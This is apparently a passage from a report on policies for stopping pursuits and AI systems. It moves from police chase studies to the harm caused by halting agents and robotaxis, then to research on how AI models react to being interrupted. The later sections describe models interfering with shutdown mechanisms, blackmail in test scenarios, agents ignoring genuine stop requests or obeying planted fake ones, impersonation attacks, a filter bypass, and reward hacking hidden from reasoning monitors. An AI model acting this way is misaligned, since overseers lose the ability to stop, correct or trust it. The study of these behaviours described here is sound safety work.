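| County, restrictive (6 years) | 2.9 | 8 | $96 | $383 | $800 |
| City, discretionary (2 years) | 2.8 | 84 | $47 | $660 | $4,000 |
| City, some traffic offences excluded (4.7 years) | 3.3 | 93 | $56 | $2,037 | $5,200 |
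| City, most restrictive (11 months) | 6.3 | 42 | $72 | $241 | $3,100 |

The correction barely changes the county's result, a fall of about three-quarters. It matters more for the city, where the most restrictive policy cut costs by nearly two-thirds according to the published figures, but by about a quarter after the correction.

Under the new policy, county chases became rarer and shorter. The average length fell from 6.2 minutes to 2.5 for chases that police called off, and from 5 minutes to 3.5 for the rest. Judging from these averages, police called off roughly three in five chases, up from about one in six. In the city, chases became longer under the strictest rule, probably because a larger share of them involved serious offences.

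The study's dollar amounts are far too low. If a life is worth $10 million, roughly the value US agencies use, its figure of $203 per chase implies one death in about 50,000 chases. The rate in the Washington State records is about one in 310. At that rate, each chase would cost about $32,000 in lives, and the county's eight fewer chases a year would save about $250,000, not the study's $1,400. The error may come from using a crash rate per mile for ordinary driving. It matters to anyone using the study to choose a policy, because a saving of $250,000 might justify losing several serious arrests, while $1,400 could hardly justify losing one.

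Gillooly and colleagues reported separately that arrest rates fell by about two percentage points after the restrictions, mainly for drunk driving and less serious offences, while arrest rates for serious violent and property crimes rose. Overall crime did not change relative to areas policed by other Virginia forces. The researchers conclude that limiting officers' discretion made the police more effective overall, but the drop in chases can explain little of the change in arrest rates. Eight fewer chases a year could directly lower the arrest rate by two points only if the county recorded about 400 offences a year, and a county of more than 90,000 people would normally record many more.

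Two neighbouring forces are too few to show what would happen elsewhere. They adopted their first restrictions within three months of each other, so neither is a good control for the other. The samples are also small, with 157 chases by the county in 13 years and 40 by the city under its strictest policy. The study does show that a restriction can halve the number of chases without a visible rise in crime. It gives no reason to expect shorter chases in general, because chase length changed in opposite directions in the two forces.

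### Keeping track of the suspect without a chase

A restrictive policy works better if police have another way to find the driver. These methods are the police form of waiting.

The cheapest alternative to a chase is to identify the driver and make the arrest another day. In the Burlington example, officers could look up the car's registration and visit the owner, or enter a stolen car's plate into a network of cameras that read number plates. Alpert said in *Police Pursuit Policy and Practice* that, unless the car is stolen, a plate number may make a chase unnecessary because most suspects go home. There are few good figures on how often police later make these arrests.

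Police can also attach a GPS tracker to a fleeing vehicle, then drop back and follow it on a map. *Pursuit Technology Impact Assessment* (Gaither, Gabriele and colleagues, 2017) describes one such system, StarChase, which uses compressed air to fire a sticky tag from behind a police car's grille. But officers first have to get within about 20 feet, which may mean driving faster. In field trials that the manufacturer ran with federal money, tagged drivers slowed to within 10 miles an hour of the speed limit in less than two minutes on average. Police caught more than 80 per cent of them, and tagging caused no injuries. The trade publication Police Magazine puts the success rate of traditional methods at about 70 per cent, but the comparison is not fair, because a car that officers can get close enough to tag may also be easier to catch.

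Gaither and colleagues independently assessed GPS tags at three police agencies. The tags seemed to increase arrests at two of them. At the third, police caught most suspects whether or not the tag stuck, according to the Police Executive Research Forum. The National Institute of Justice's *Case Study of a GPS Tracking Tool Designed to Aid in Police Vehicle Pursuits* (2017) adds that inconsistent records made the overall effect hard to assess. The evidence that tagged drivers slow down is more useful than the arrest rates for deciding whether to hold back, though it comes from the manufacturer's trials.

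Aircraft have higher reported success rates. The Police Executive Research Forum cites research in which police caught 83 per cent of suspects in Baltimore and 91 per cent in Miami-Dade when a helicopter took part. But most chases end within minutes, often before a helicopter can arrive. The sheriff's office in Harris County, Texas, which covers 1,778 square miles, used one in only 22 per cent of its chases in 2020. Its crews normally try to stay unseen so the driver thinks the chase is over and slows down. Police who expect a driver to flee can improve their chances of catching the driver by waiting until the helicopter is overhead before signalling for a stop.

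In 2023, when the Forum published its guide, drones were less useful during chases because they took too long to launch and federal rules generally required someone to keep them in sight. Harris County used them mainly after a chase, to find people who had run off on foot and hidden on rooftops or behind buildings.

Officers can also place spiked strips by the tyres of a parked car, so that the tyres deflate if the driver tries to leave. Throwing a strip in front of a moving car is much more dangerous. Gaither and colleagues cite a memorial list of 27 officers killed while using such strips between 1996 and October 2015.

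### The case for leaving room to chase

Critics say fixed rules reward drivers for fleeing. The US Supreme Court made this argument in *Scott v. Harris* (2007), a case about an officer who rammed a fleeing car and left its driver paralysed. Lum and Fachner report that the Court found for the officer and rejected a policy of not chasing because it might give people a reason to flee whenever police tried to stop them. Art Acevedo, then police chief of Aurora, Colorado, told the Police Executive Research Forum's 2023 meeting that very violent people were driving off because they knew police would not follow. He said he believed many more people were dying as a result, but gave no figures.

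Steve Strachan, who led Washington's association of sheriffs and police chiefs, said that the number of drivers fleeing the State Patrol had risen to 8 to 10 times its earlier level, while the number of chases had stayed the same or fallen slightly. His own association had previously reported that fleeing had roughly doubled, and the University of Washington found that State Patrol chases fell by 70 per cent from their peak. It is plausible that fleeing increased, but doubtful that it increased as much as he said.

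Before the 2023 meeting, Alpert had answered the general objection that fewer chases lead to more crime. A letter from the Police Executive Research Forum quoted him as saying that not everyone flees under a restrictive policy and that there was no evidence that such policies caused the rise in car thefts. The doctoral study of Washington's law weakens his point about thefts, because it found them well above the level expected without the law.

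Another objection is that officers often don't know whom they are chasing. A driver who flees over a missing headlight might be a murderer, and a rule based on the known offence would let that person go. This happens, but rarely. In Harris County, 3 of 410 chases in 2020 led to murder charges. At the Police Executive Research Forum's crash and injury rates for chases in general, 410 chases would cause more than 120 crashes, and 20 to 70 of the chases would injure or kill someone. A restrictive policy might also have allowed some of the chases that led to murder charges, since police may have known beforehand that the driver was a murder suspect.

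A fixed rule can also allow for facts that emerge later. Under the guide, an officer who is briefly following a driver to note the number plate may give chase if a check on the driver reveals a suspected violent crime and an imminent threat. Fayetteville, North Carolina, lets a supervisor approve a chase outside its normal rule in exceptional circumstances. A hunch alone would not justify a chase under either policy.

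Drunk drivers are a harder case, because they were dangerous before police arrived. Los Angeles still chases them, and Michel Moore, then its police chief, told the 2023 meeting that crashes involving alcohol kill about 1,200 people a year in California. That harm justifies a chase only if the chase reduces it. Alpert likes to repeat a woman's remark at a conference against drunk driving that the only thing worse than a drunk driver was one being chased by the police. In Los Angeles officers can often drop back while an aircraft follows the car, and if the driver keeps running red lights, Moore said, everyone pulls off.

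## What an abrupt stop can damage

Any harm from abruptly stopping an AI system comes from what it leaves behind or from whatever was relying on it. An overseer can check for half-finished work, people and services that depended on the system, machines it was controlling, and evidence that would disappear when it halts.

Only the damage that stopping adds should count against it. If the agent moving customer records has already altered 300 billing files, someone will have to repair them whether or not the employee presses the button, so those files are not a reason to keep the agent running. Damage to the record in transit when the agent stops does count. Published incident reports rarely separate the two kinds of damage, because the people who write them are describing the whole incident and have no reason to.

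### Work left half done

Half-finished work does little harm if someone can safely repeat the last step. Copying a customer's address into a database a second time leaves the same address there, but charging the customer's card again takes the money twice. Engineers call a step idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. For any other step, someone has to find out whether it ran before restarting the job. The harm from a stop therefore depends more on how many steps are in doubt, and how long they take to check, than on how much work remains.

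Yan's study of coding agents, which edit files and run commands for programmers, shows how hard the checking can be. Yan used a script to collect 1,161 reports from the public issue trackers of Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The script ranked them by signs of a consequential action, a stated expectation of control, and an attempt to step in or recover. Yan then judged 106 reports, 16 from an earlier search and 90 from the top of the ranking. To qualify, a report had to show what the user wanted, what control the user expected, and an action or change of control with real consequences. It also had to show either that the agent seemed to have crossed a boundary or that a stop or recovery had failed. Twenty-eight reports qualified, describing 30 episodes.

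For each episode, Yan coded what the user had relied on, where in the agent the control failed, when the user noticed, whether stepping in contained the problem, and how much repair followed. To limit hindsight bias, Yan rated each action's possible consequences before coding the actual ones. But nobody else coded the episodes, and Yan planned to recode about a fifth of them to check for consistency but didn't. New kinds of fault were still turning up in the last batch of reports, so the 30 episodes don't cover the full range of faults.

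Users who stepped in contained the problem fully in 6 episodes, partly in 8, and not at all in 8. In the remaining episodes they did not try, or the outcome is unknown. Yan rated the repair work moderate or worse in 18 of the 19 cases where reports described it. Much of that work presumably dealt with damage the agent had done before anyone intervened, so the ratings overstate the harm caused by stopping. The individual cases show more clearly what damage an interruption adds.

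In one of them, Codex Desktop shut down unexpectedly mid-session. The user resumed, completed the work and moved on to other things. After two restarts, the newer conversation had vanished and an old checkpoint had reappeared with a Continue button. The user's problem, in Yan's words, was "which version of the state is real?" The user did not press Continue, because replaying the old step might have repeated work that already had real effects.

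Other Codex users had a similar problem when they resumed interrupted tasks. The history on the screen jumped back to an earlier point, so they risked repeating finished work that was still saved on disk. People who reported the fault traced its cause, and Yan confirmed it in Codex's published code. When the program read back its saved records, it skipped any that it could not decode, including one that stored a usage figure as 82.0 instead of a whole number. It then reused a record number already taken, and the displayed history froze. The developers' fix prevents new cases but does not repair histories that are already stuck, and some users resorted to editing the saved files by hand.

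A third party can also cause damage by retrying work that is already done. In another Codex case, one component reported an error after a different component had completed the change. The error message prompted a retry, which created duplicate work. Nobody had stopped anything in this case, but a stop can leave the same kind of contradictory record. Joshi found that his harness had logged a command as aborted even though the command ran to the end.

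One case counts against gentle stops. A Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" after the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to reverse its edits without checking for unsaved work that the command could erase. The user's message had gone to the model as text, and the model responded with another action. Killing the program would have left the unwanted edits in place but prevented the reversal.

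None of these interruptions caused a documented disaster. They mostly took up the time of skilled people who had logs and often the source code to work from. Yan suspects that users of less transparent agents would have more trouble. In the database example, a reliable log of completed records would leave only one record in doubt, which the employee could check in minutes. Without such a log, someone would have to compare all 80,000 records.

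### People and services that depend on the system

The people who lose most from a stop may have had nothing to do with the misbehaviour. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all their users because of possible misuse by a few. It had released them three days earlier. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had automated filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Perez.

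At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order under export-control rules. The order took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the public model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

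The government did not publish the order, and its letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the government's reasons. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities despite its filters. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. If the same method had given the public the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, even a few days' delay could have been harmful, and officials may not have known on 12 June how much of that ability the method would provide.

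Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. But it argued that no developer could yet make a model immune to every bypass, so recalling models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but its comparison with other models is still strong evidence because outsiders with access to those models could repeat the test.

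Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and the next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days from withdrawal to return.

Two things limited the damage to ordinary users. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so people could move their work to a weaker one, and nobody had relied on Fable 5 for more than three days. A company that had built its products around a model for a year would have had far more to lose. But customers could not plan for the model's return, because Anthropic had still announced no date ten days into the suspension (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). Tech Jacks Solutions also reported that researchers had signed open letters demanding the model's restoration, and that members of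 Congress from both parties had asked for the order's legal justification.

Some of the harm outlasted the suspension. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and the system passes those requests to an older model.

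The cyber-defenders probably lost more per user, because they used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses before attackers did. Even the first to regain access went two weeks without it. Anthropic's statements include no figures for delayed repairs or for attacks that defenders might have prevented, so the harm to them is plausible but unmeasured.

People had found a way round the model's filters; the model had not exceeded its limits on its own initiative. The episode still shows how a stop can affect more people than it is aimed at, because the order was aimed at foreign nationals and the only switch available cut off everybody. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality. An overseer inside a company can have the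 same difficulty on a smaller scale. If ten agents share one database password, revoking it to stop the agent that is changing billing files also stops the other nine. An estimate of the harm needs to include everyone who depends on whatever the overseer would switch off, which may be many more people than depend on the one agent.

### Physical danger

When software controls a machine, stopping it can injure someone. Perez notes that even an escalator can hurt its riders if somebody presses the stop button without cause. Two robotaxi cases show in more detail how this happens. In both, the cars were carrying out safety responses that engineers had programmed in advance. No overseer saw misbehaviour and decided to stop them, so the cases show what a badly placed stop can do, but not how well overseers decide when to stop a system.

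On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. It stopped, but less than a tenth of a second later it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles an hour.

The engineering firm Exponent investigated why the car moved again, and Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with California's utilities regulator. Depending on the type of collision, the car's software could order an emergency stop or have the car pull over to the outermost lane. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision system relied on detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the frontal impact as a side impact and had the car pull over.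 The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but its map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place. It stopped for good 8.8 seconds after first hitting her, and only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault requiring an immediate halt.

Federal records give the same cause. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 units of the driving software, Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and that an update would have kept the car stationary. NHTSA examined 2,759 reports of how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians and after collisions. Only five involved a collision with a pedestrian, and three of those caused injuries, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). NHTSA closed its investigation in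 January 2025, after Cruise had recalled the software and ceased operations.

Pulling over is a controlled stop in the sense used for AI agents, because the car moves to a safer place before halting. In this case an abrupt stop would have been safer. During a controlled stop the system keeps acting for a while, so the result depends on how good its information about its surroundings is, and the crash had just made that information worse. Exponent observed that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking what it was.

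Two years later, the Waymo cars that stalled in San Francisco did harm by staying where they were. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for a reply.

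SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. That figure probably counts stoppages rather than separate cars, because Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put the San Francisco fleet at about 1,000, and The Voice of San Francisco reported almost 1,600 stoppages. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. San Francisco's fire, police and emergency management departments also told the state regulator of three events that directly affected firefighters, but cautioned that city records could not give a complete account.

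Hundreds of Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco waited at dark junctions for a person's approval, which is sensible for a single car, but together they overwhelmed the people who could release them. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's line for first responders, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, and staff might have to free them in a particular order, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law. A company that halts a thousand AI agents at once could have the same problem if it has only six people to deal with their unfinished work.

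Waymo eventually stopped its service. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since begun giving the cars more information about power cuts, so they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out.

Most office agents control no machinery, so an overseer can assume that stopping one poses no physical danger. When an agent controls a vehicle, a pump or a hospital's heating, the danger depends on what the equipment does when its instructions stop, and may change from minute to minute. For example, a car might endanger people if it stopped across the entrance to a fire station, but not if it stopped in a depot at midnight.

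### Lost evidence

An agent's program may keep recent exchanges with the model, commands waiting to run, and unsaved results only in working memory, and an abrupt stop can erase them all. In one of Yan's cases, Codex rejected a review that the user had explicitly approved, and it kept the rejection only in memory, so nobody could retrieve it afterwards.

A missing record slows every later repair, because the company cannot tell which billing files the agent changed or whether its instructions allowed the changes. It also makes false alarms harder to recognise. If the employee stops the agent needlessly and the stop erases the evidence that the agent was doing nothing wrong, the company will probably count the stop as a success and repeat it the next time the same alarm goes off.

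Even a delay in reaching the evidence can do damage, as it did after the Cruise crash. The car had recorded the whole event, but the longest video available to staff that night was a 14-second clip that did not show the car dragging the pedestrian. At 12:16 a.m., Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement for reporters that the car had stopped completely as soon as it hit the pedestrian. A press release at 12:53 did not mention that the car had moved again. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14, but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28, when it had finished processing all the car's other data.

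The delay explains Cruise's inaccurate first account, but not its conduct when it met regulators later that day. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation Cruise published with Exponent's, found that staff played or tried to play the full video without pointing out the dragging, and that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars three weeks later.

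Evidence is much safer if copies exist outside the system before anyone needs to stop it. Anthropic's policy is to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the filters, though it acknowledges that this has real drawbacks with customers. Those records can survive when the company switches the model off. Few overseers can rely on the law to tell them what to keep. Perez surveyed forty laws and other instruments for governing AI and found that none fully specified what people must preserve when they halt a system.

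Letting an agent run can also destroy evidence, because the agent may overwrite files or logs that investigators would need. The risk of losing evidence in a stop therefore justifies a ten-second delay to copy the logs, if the agent would do little harm in that time, but it seldom justifies leaving the agent running for an hour.

### Estimating the damage before a stop

An overseer with a minute to decide only needs to estimate the damage well enough to tell an inconvenience from a serious loss. The overseer can use the following questions to roughly estimate each kind of damage. The example figures, for the agent that is moving customer records, are invented.

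1. **How many steps would be in doubt, and how long would each take to check?** With a reliable log, the answer might be one record and five minutes. With no log, checking 80,000 records at one a second would take about 22 hours.
2. **Who depends on the thing being switched off, and how much longer would they go without it?** If 40,000 customers could not log in for an extra three hours, and one in a hundred tried each hour, the stop would cause 1,200 failed logins. Any other agents that share the database password would add to this.
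3. **What would any machine do when its instructions ceased, and who is near it?** The database agent controls no machine, so the answer is nothing and nobody. For a vehicle, the overseer should consider the worst injury that is reasonably likely where the vehicle is now, and ask how many others would halt at the same time.
4. **Which records exist only in the running program, and how long would it take to copy them?** If a ten-second copy would spare investigators two days of reconstruction, stopping without it costs two days' work.

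## How AI systems react to being interrupted or corrected

A fleeing driver speeds up because the police are behind him, so the chase creates some of the danger. Similarly, if trying to stop an AI system led it to do harm it would not otherwise have done, that would count against stopping it. But if an employee tells an AI agent to stop and it keeps changing forty billing files a minute, the company is no worse off than if the employee had said nothing, unless the employee assumes the order worked and stops watching.

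Researchers have counted both kinds of behaviour as resistance to shutdown, which is one reason the rates they report range from under 1 per cent to 97 per cent.

### Why the published rates differ so much

*Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the highest rate of interference with shutdown, based on more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model worked on a simple task in a computer environment that also contained its shutdown mechanism, and a notice warned that the shutdown would come before the task was finished. Some models interfered with the mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs, even when their instructions told them not to.

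Interfering with a shutdown mechanism is the nearest experimental match to a driver who flees, because a model has no reason to do it unless a shutdown is coming. But 97 per cent is the worst result and isn't typical. The cause is also unclear. In a July 2025 post, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda asked whether the behaviour reflects self-preservation or ambiguous instructions. A model told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown can't do both. Clearer instructions might fix that conflict, but they would be less likely to fix a drive to keep running.

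*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure of 15.8 per cent, but for a different measure. The researchers used language models to write thousands of workplace scenarios that contained no malicious request and always allowed a safe way to deal with the problem. Each scenario put the agent under one of five kinds of pressure or temptation, such as a chance to cut corners or the threat of being shut down or restricted. The researchers ran 21 models as agents with working tools, and another model judged whether each agent had done something harmful, such as deceiving someone or leaking private data. People who checked 60 of the runs agreed with that judgement 95 per cent of the time.

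The 15.8 per cent is the share of shutdown-or-restriction scenarios in which the agent took the harmful action the judge was looking for. An agent that leaked patient records because it was about to lose a permission would count even if it then stopped when asked, while one that ignored a stop request but harmed nobody might not. The figure is also an average over 21 models, while 97 per cent is a maximum.

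The agents did less harm when threatened with shutdown than when they could save effort by taking a shortcut. They did harm in 26 per cent of the shortcut scenarios, and in 20.9 per cent of scenarios averaged over all five pressures. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers have trained specifically against shutdown resistance. But every scenario included some pressure, so their results can't show how much harm the threat of shutdown added.

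Blackmail was very rare, occurring in 0.3 per cent of the scenarios designed to test for it. This rate is compatible with the well-known experiments of 2025, which *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes as including scenarios where models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Researchers wrote those scenarios by hand to find out whether a model would ever do this. A few extreme scenarios can show that blackmail is possible, but not how often an overseer should expect it.

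### Stop requests in the middle of real work

Most often, an overseer just wants to know whether an agent in the middle of a job will stop when asked. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by cutting off recordings of agents at work at chosen points, adding a stop request and having a model continue from there. It used 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Seven models were each tested with six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

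A stop request that appears in an agent's text might come from its operator or from an attacker, and earlier tests often gave the model no way to tell which. ShutdownMod lets the model check a digital signature before it decides whether to stop, postpone or refuse. The researchers counted postponing, refusing and continuing the task as failures to comply.

With the check available, the seven models failed to comply in an average of 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Rates differed widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B, whose weights anyone can download, failed to comply in 11.7 per cent of tests on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent on any of the three.

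Some models confirmed that a request to stop was genuine and still did not stop. These cases made up 61 per cent of the failures on SWE-chat, but fewer than one in a hundred tests. In 18.5 per cent of the SWE-chat failures that the researchers classified by reason, the model agreed to stop and did not ask for more time, but mistakenly chose the option to postpone.

The wording of the stop request affected how agents responded. One version said that the agent had used 95 per cent of its token budget (its allowance of text) and must terminate immediately. Kimi K3 took this as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A message that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes produced the fewest failures in all three sets of recordings. When an overseer has to stop an agent, it is probably better to say that the work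 is no longer needed than to announce a deadline.

In most failures on the two programming benchmarks, the model issued its next command as if nothing had happened. The resulting harm is mainly the harm that waiting would have caused.

Models may behave better when a test is obvious. The researchers had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to be a test. The estimates averaged above 0.94 for both benchmarks and 0.79 for the SWE-chat tests. The same two models gave transcripts of genuine use 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked no more artificial than real work. The SWE-chat rate of 1.4 per cent therefore deserves more weight than the benchmark rates. ShutdownMod can't detect an agent that prevents its operator from sending a stop request. It also doesn't measure damage, because the controller blocked the commands the models proposed on the benchmarks.

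### Whether the moment of interruption matters

On SWE-bench, agents tended to be hardest to stop near the end of a task. The failure rate rose from 0.3 per cent in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2 per cent in the last, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent. In late responses, agents more often gave as their reason that the work was nearly done.

On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, failures peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end. Qwen was hardest to stop at the start, failing 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.9 per cent at the end. Its early responses often described the request as suspicious, though it seldom used the signature check. On SWE-chat, position made almost no difference, and the failure rate was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent in every fifth of the recording.

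These results give an overseer no general reason to stop early or late. They measure position by counting messages, so the halfway point of a recording may be far from the halfway point of the work. The choice of model mattered more than the timing. The agent's current action, such as moving a record between databases, is a better guide to when to interrupt it.

### Stopping on the word of a stranger

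An agent that stops when anyone tells it to is also a problem. Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests with stop requests that the models could not verify. They also hid fake stop requests in files and query results that the agents read. The correct response to these was to keep working. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, check available | Ignored a genuine request, no check | Stopped on a planted request, no check |
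|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

When models couldn't verify requests to stop, those that obeyed genuine requests most reliably also tended to be the easiest to stop with a fake. Fable 5 resisted nearly all the fakes but ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests. Once it could verify them, it ignored none. Much apparent resistance may therefore be uncertainty about who is asking, which a company can reduce by giving its agents a reliable way to recognise the operator. Each model received only 32 planted requests, all using the wording that models had obeyed most often when it was genuine, so other fakes might work less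 well.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in agents with email accounts, memory and control of their own machines. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. One changed a display name to match that of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the account number had not changed, and refused. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name as proof. It then deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let the impostor reassign control. In their summary, the researchers also list a system shutdown among the orders the agent carried out, but in a screenshot caption they describe it only as beginning to prepare one.

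In another case, the stranger did not pretend to be the owner. The agent, called Ash, had published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and said each remedy Ash offered was inadequate. Ash removed the names from its memory files, then agreed to leave the server and stopped serving other users. After more than an hour, its owner told it to stay, and it complied at once. These cases were successful attempts to break the agents, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

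Ash also failed to stop after promising to leave. It announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it responded again whenever someone new addressed it, because it could not mute messages or halt its own program. An overseer who takes an agent's word that it has stopped could make the same mistake as one who trusts a log entry marked "aborted".

### What a learning system learns from interruptions

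Interruptions can also change how a system behaves later, if it learns from experience. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) explains this with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. Fetching matters more, so it earns a higher score. But it often rains, and when it does someone switches the robot off and carries it back in.

Suppose a robot earns 6 points for sorting indoors, 10 for completing a trip outside, and nothing for an interrupted trip. If it rains on half of all trips and a person interrupts those trips, the robot averages 5 points per trip outside. Because that is less than 6, it learns to stay indoors, even though the person only meant to keep it dry.

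How an AI system reacts to being interrupted depends on how it learns. Two standard methods estimate the value of an action by adding the points it earns immediately to the value of what comes next, but they differ in what they count as coming next. For example, a trip might have two steps, going out (0 points) and fetching a box (10 points), but when it rains, a person makes the system return indoors (0 points) instead of fetching the box.

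- Sarsa uses the step that actually followed, so it values going out at 0 + (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 5. The robot stays in and sorts.
- Q-learning uses the best step available, whether or not the robot took it. It values going out at 0 + 10 = 10, and the robot keeps fetching boxes.

Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if interruptions do not change the behaviour it eventually learns, so that it ends up acting as though nobody would interrupt it again. Such a system does not learn to avoid interruptions or to seek them, as a robot might if it earned points for being carried indoors. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions and that a modified version of Sarsa can have it too. One condition is that the system still completes its task without interruption often enough to learn the value of doing so.

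A robot described as "safely interruptible" can still fall if someone switches it off on a staircase. It also doesn't learn from the reason for an interruption, so if people stop it because of rain, it will keep going out in the rain. If rain damages the robot, its designers have to include that damage in the score it learns to maximize.

Most agents built on language models do not learn while they work, so one stop is unlikely to teach them anything. But their developers may later train new models on records of past tasks. If those records give an interrupted task a score of zero, training could reward whatever behaviour makes interruptions less likely, just as the scores kept the robot indoors. Perez thinks engineers have made real progress on keeping AI systems from resisting interruption but have no robust solution.

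### Corrections that hide the problem

Correcting a system instead of stopping it can produce a reaction that is harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer can read it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, found that reading this reasoning can be far more effective for detecting reward hacking than watching only what a model does. In reward hacking, a model earns its score through a shortcut without doing the job properly.

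Penalising a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning may reduce the mentions without reducing the shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. During training, words connected with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

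If the signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while open ones fell only from 89 to 80, far less than the drop in vocabulary suggests. An overseer who tracked the vocabulary would have thought the problem was more than half solved while it was getting worse.

In a comparable run where the scoring process could not see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the silence. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode was a single small run, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. The direction of the effect makes sense because training rewards whatever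 raises the score, and not mentioning the shortcut raises it as surely as not taking it.

This is especially dangerous for an overseer who plans to wait, because such a penalty makes the record less truthful, and the overseer needs that record to correct the system later.

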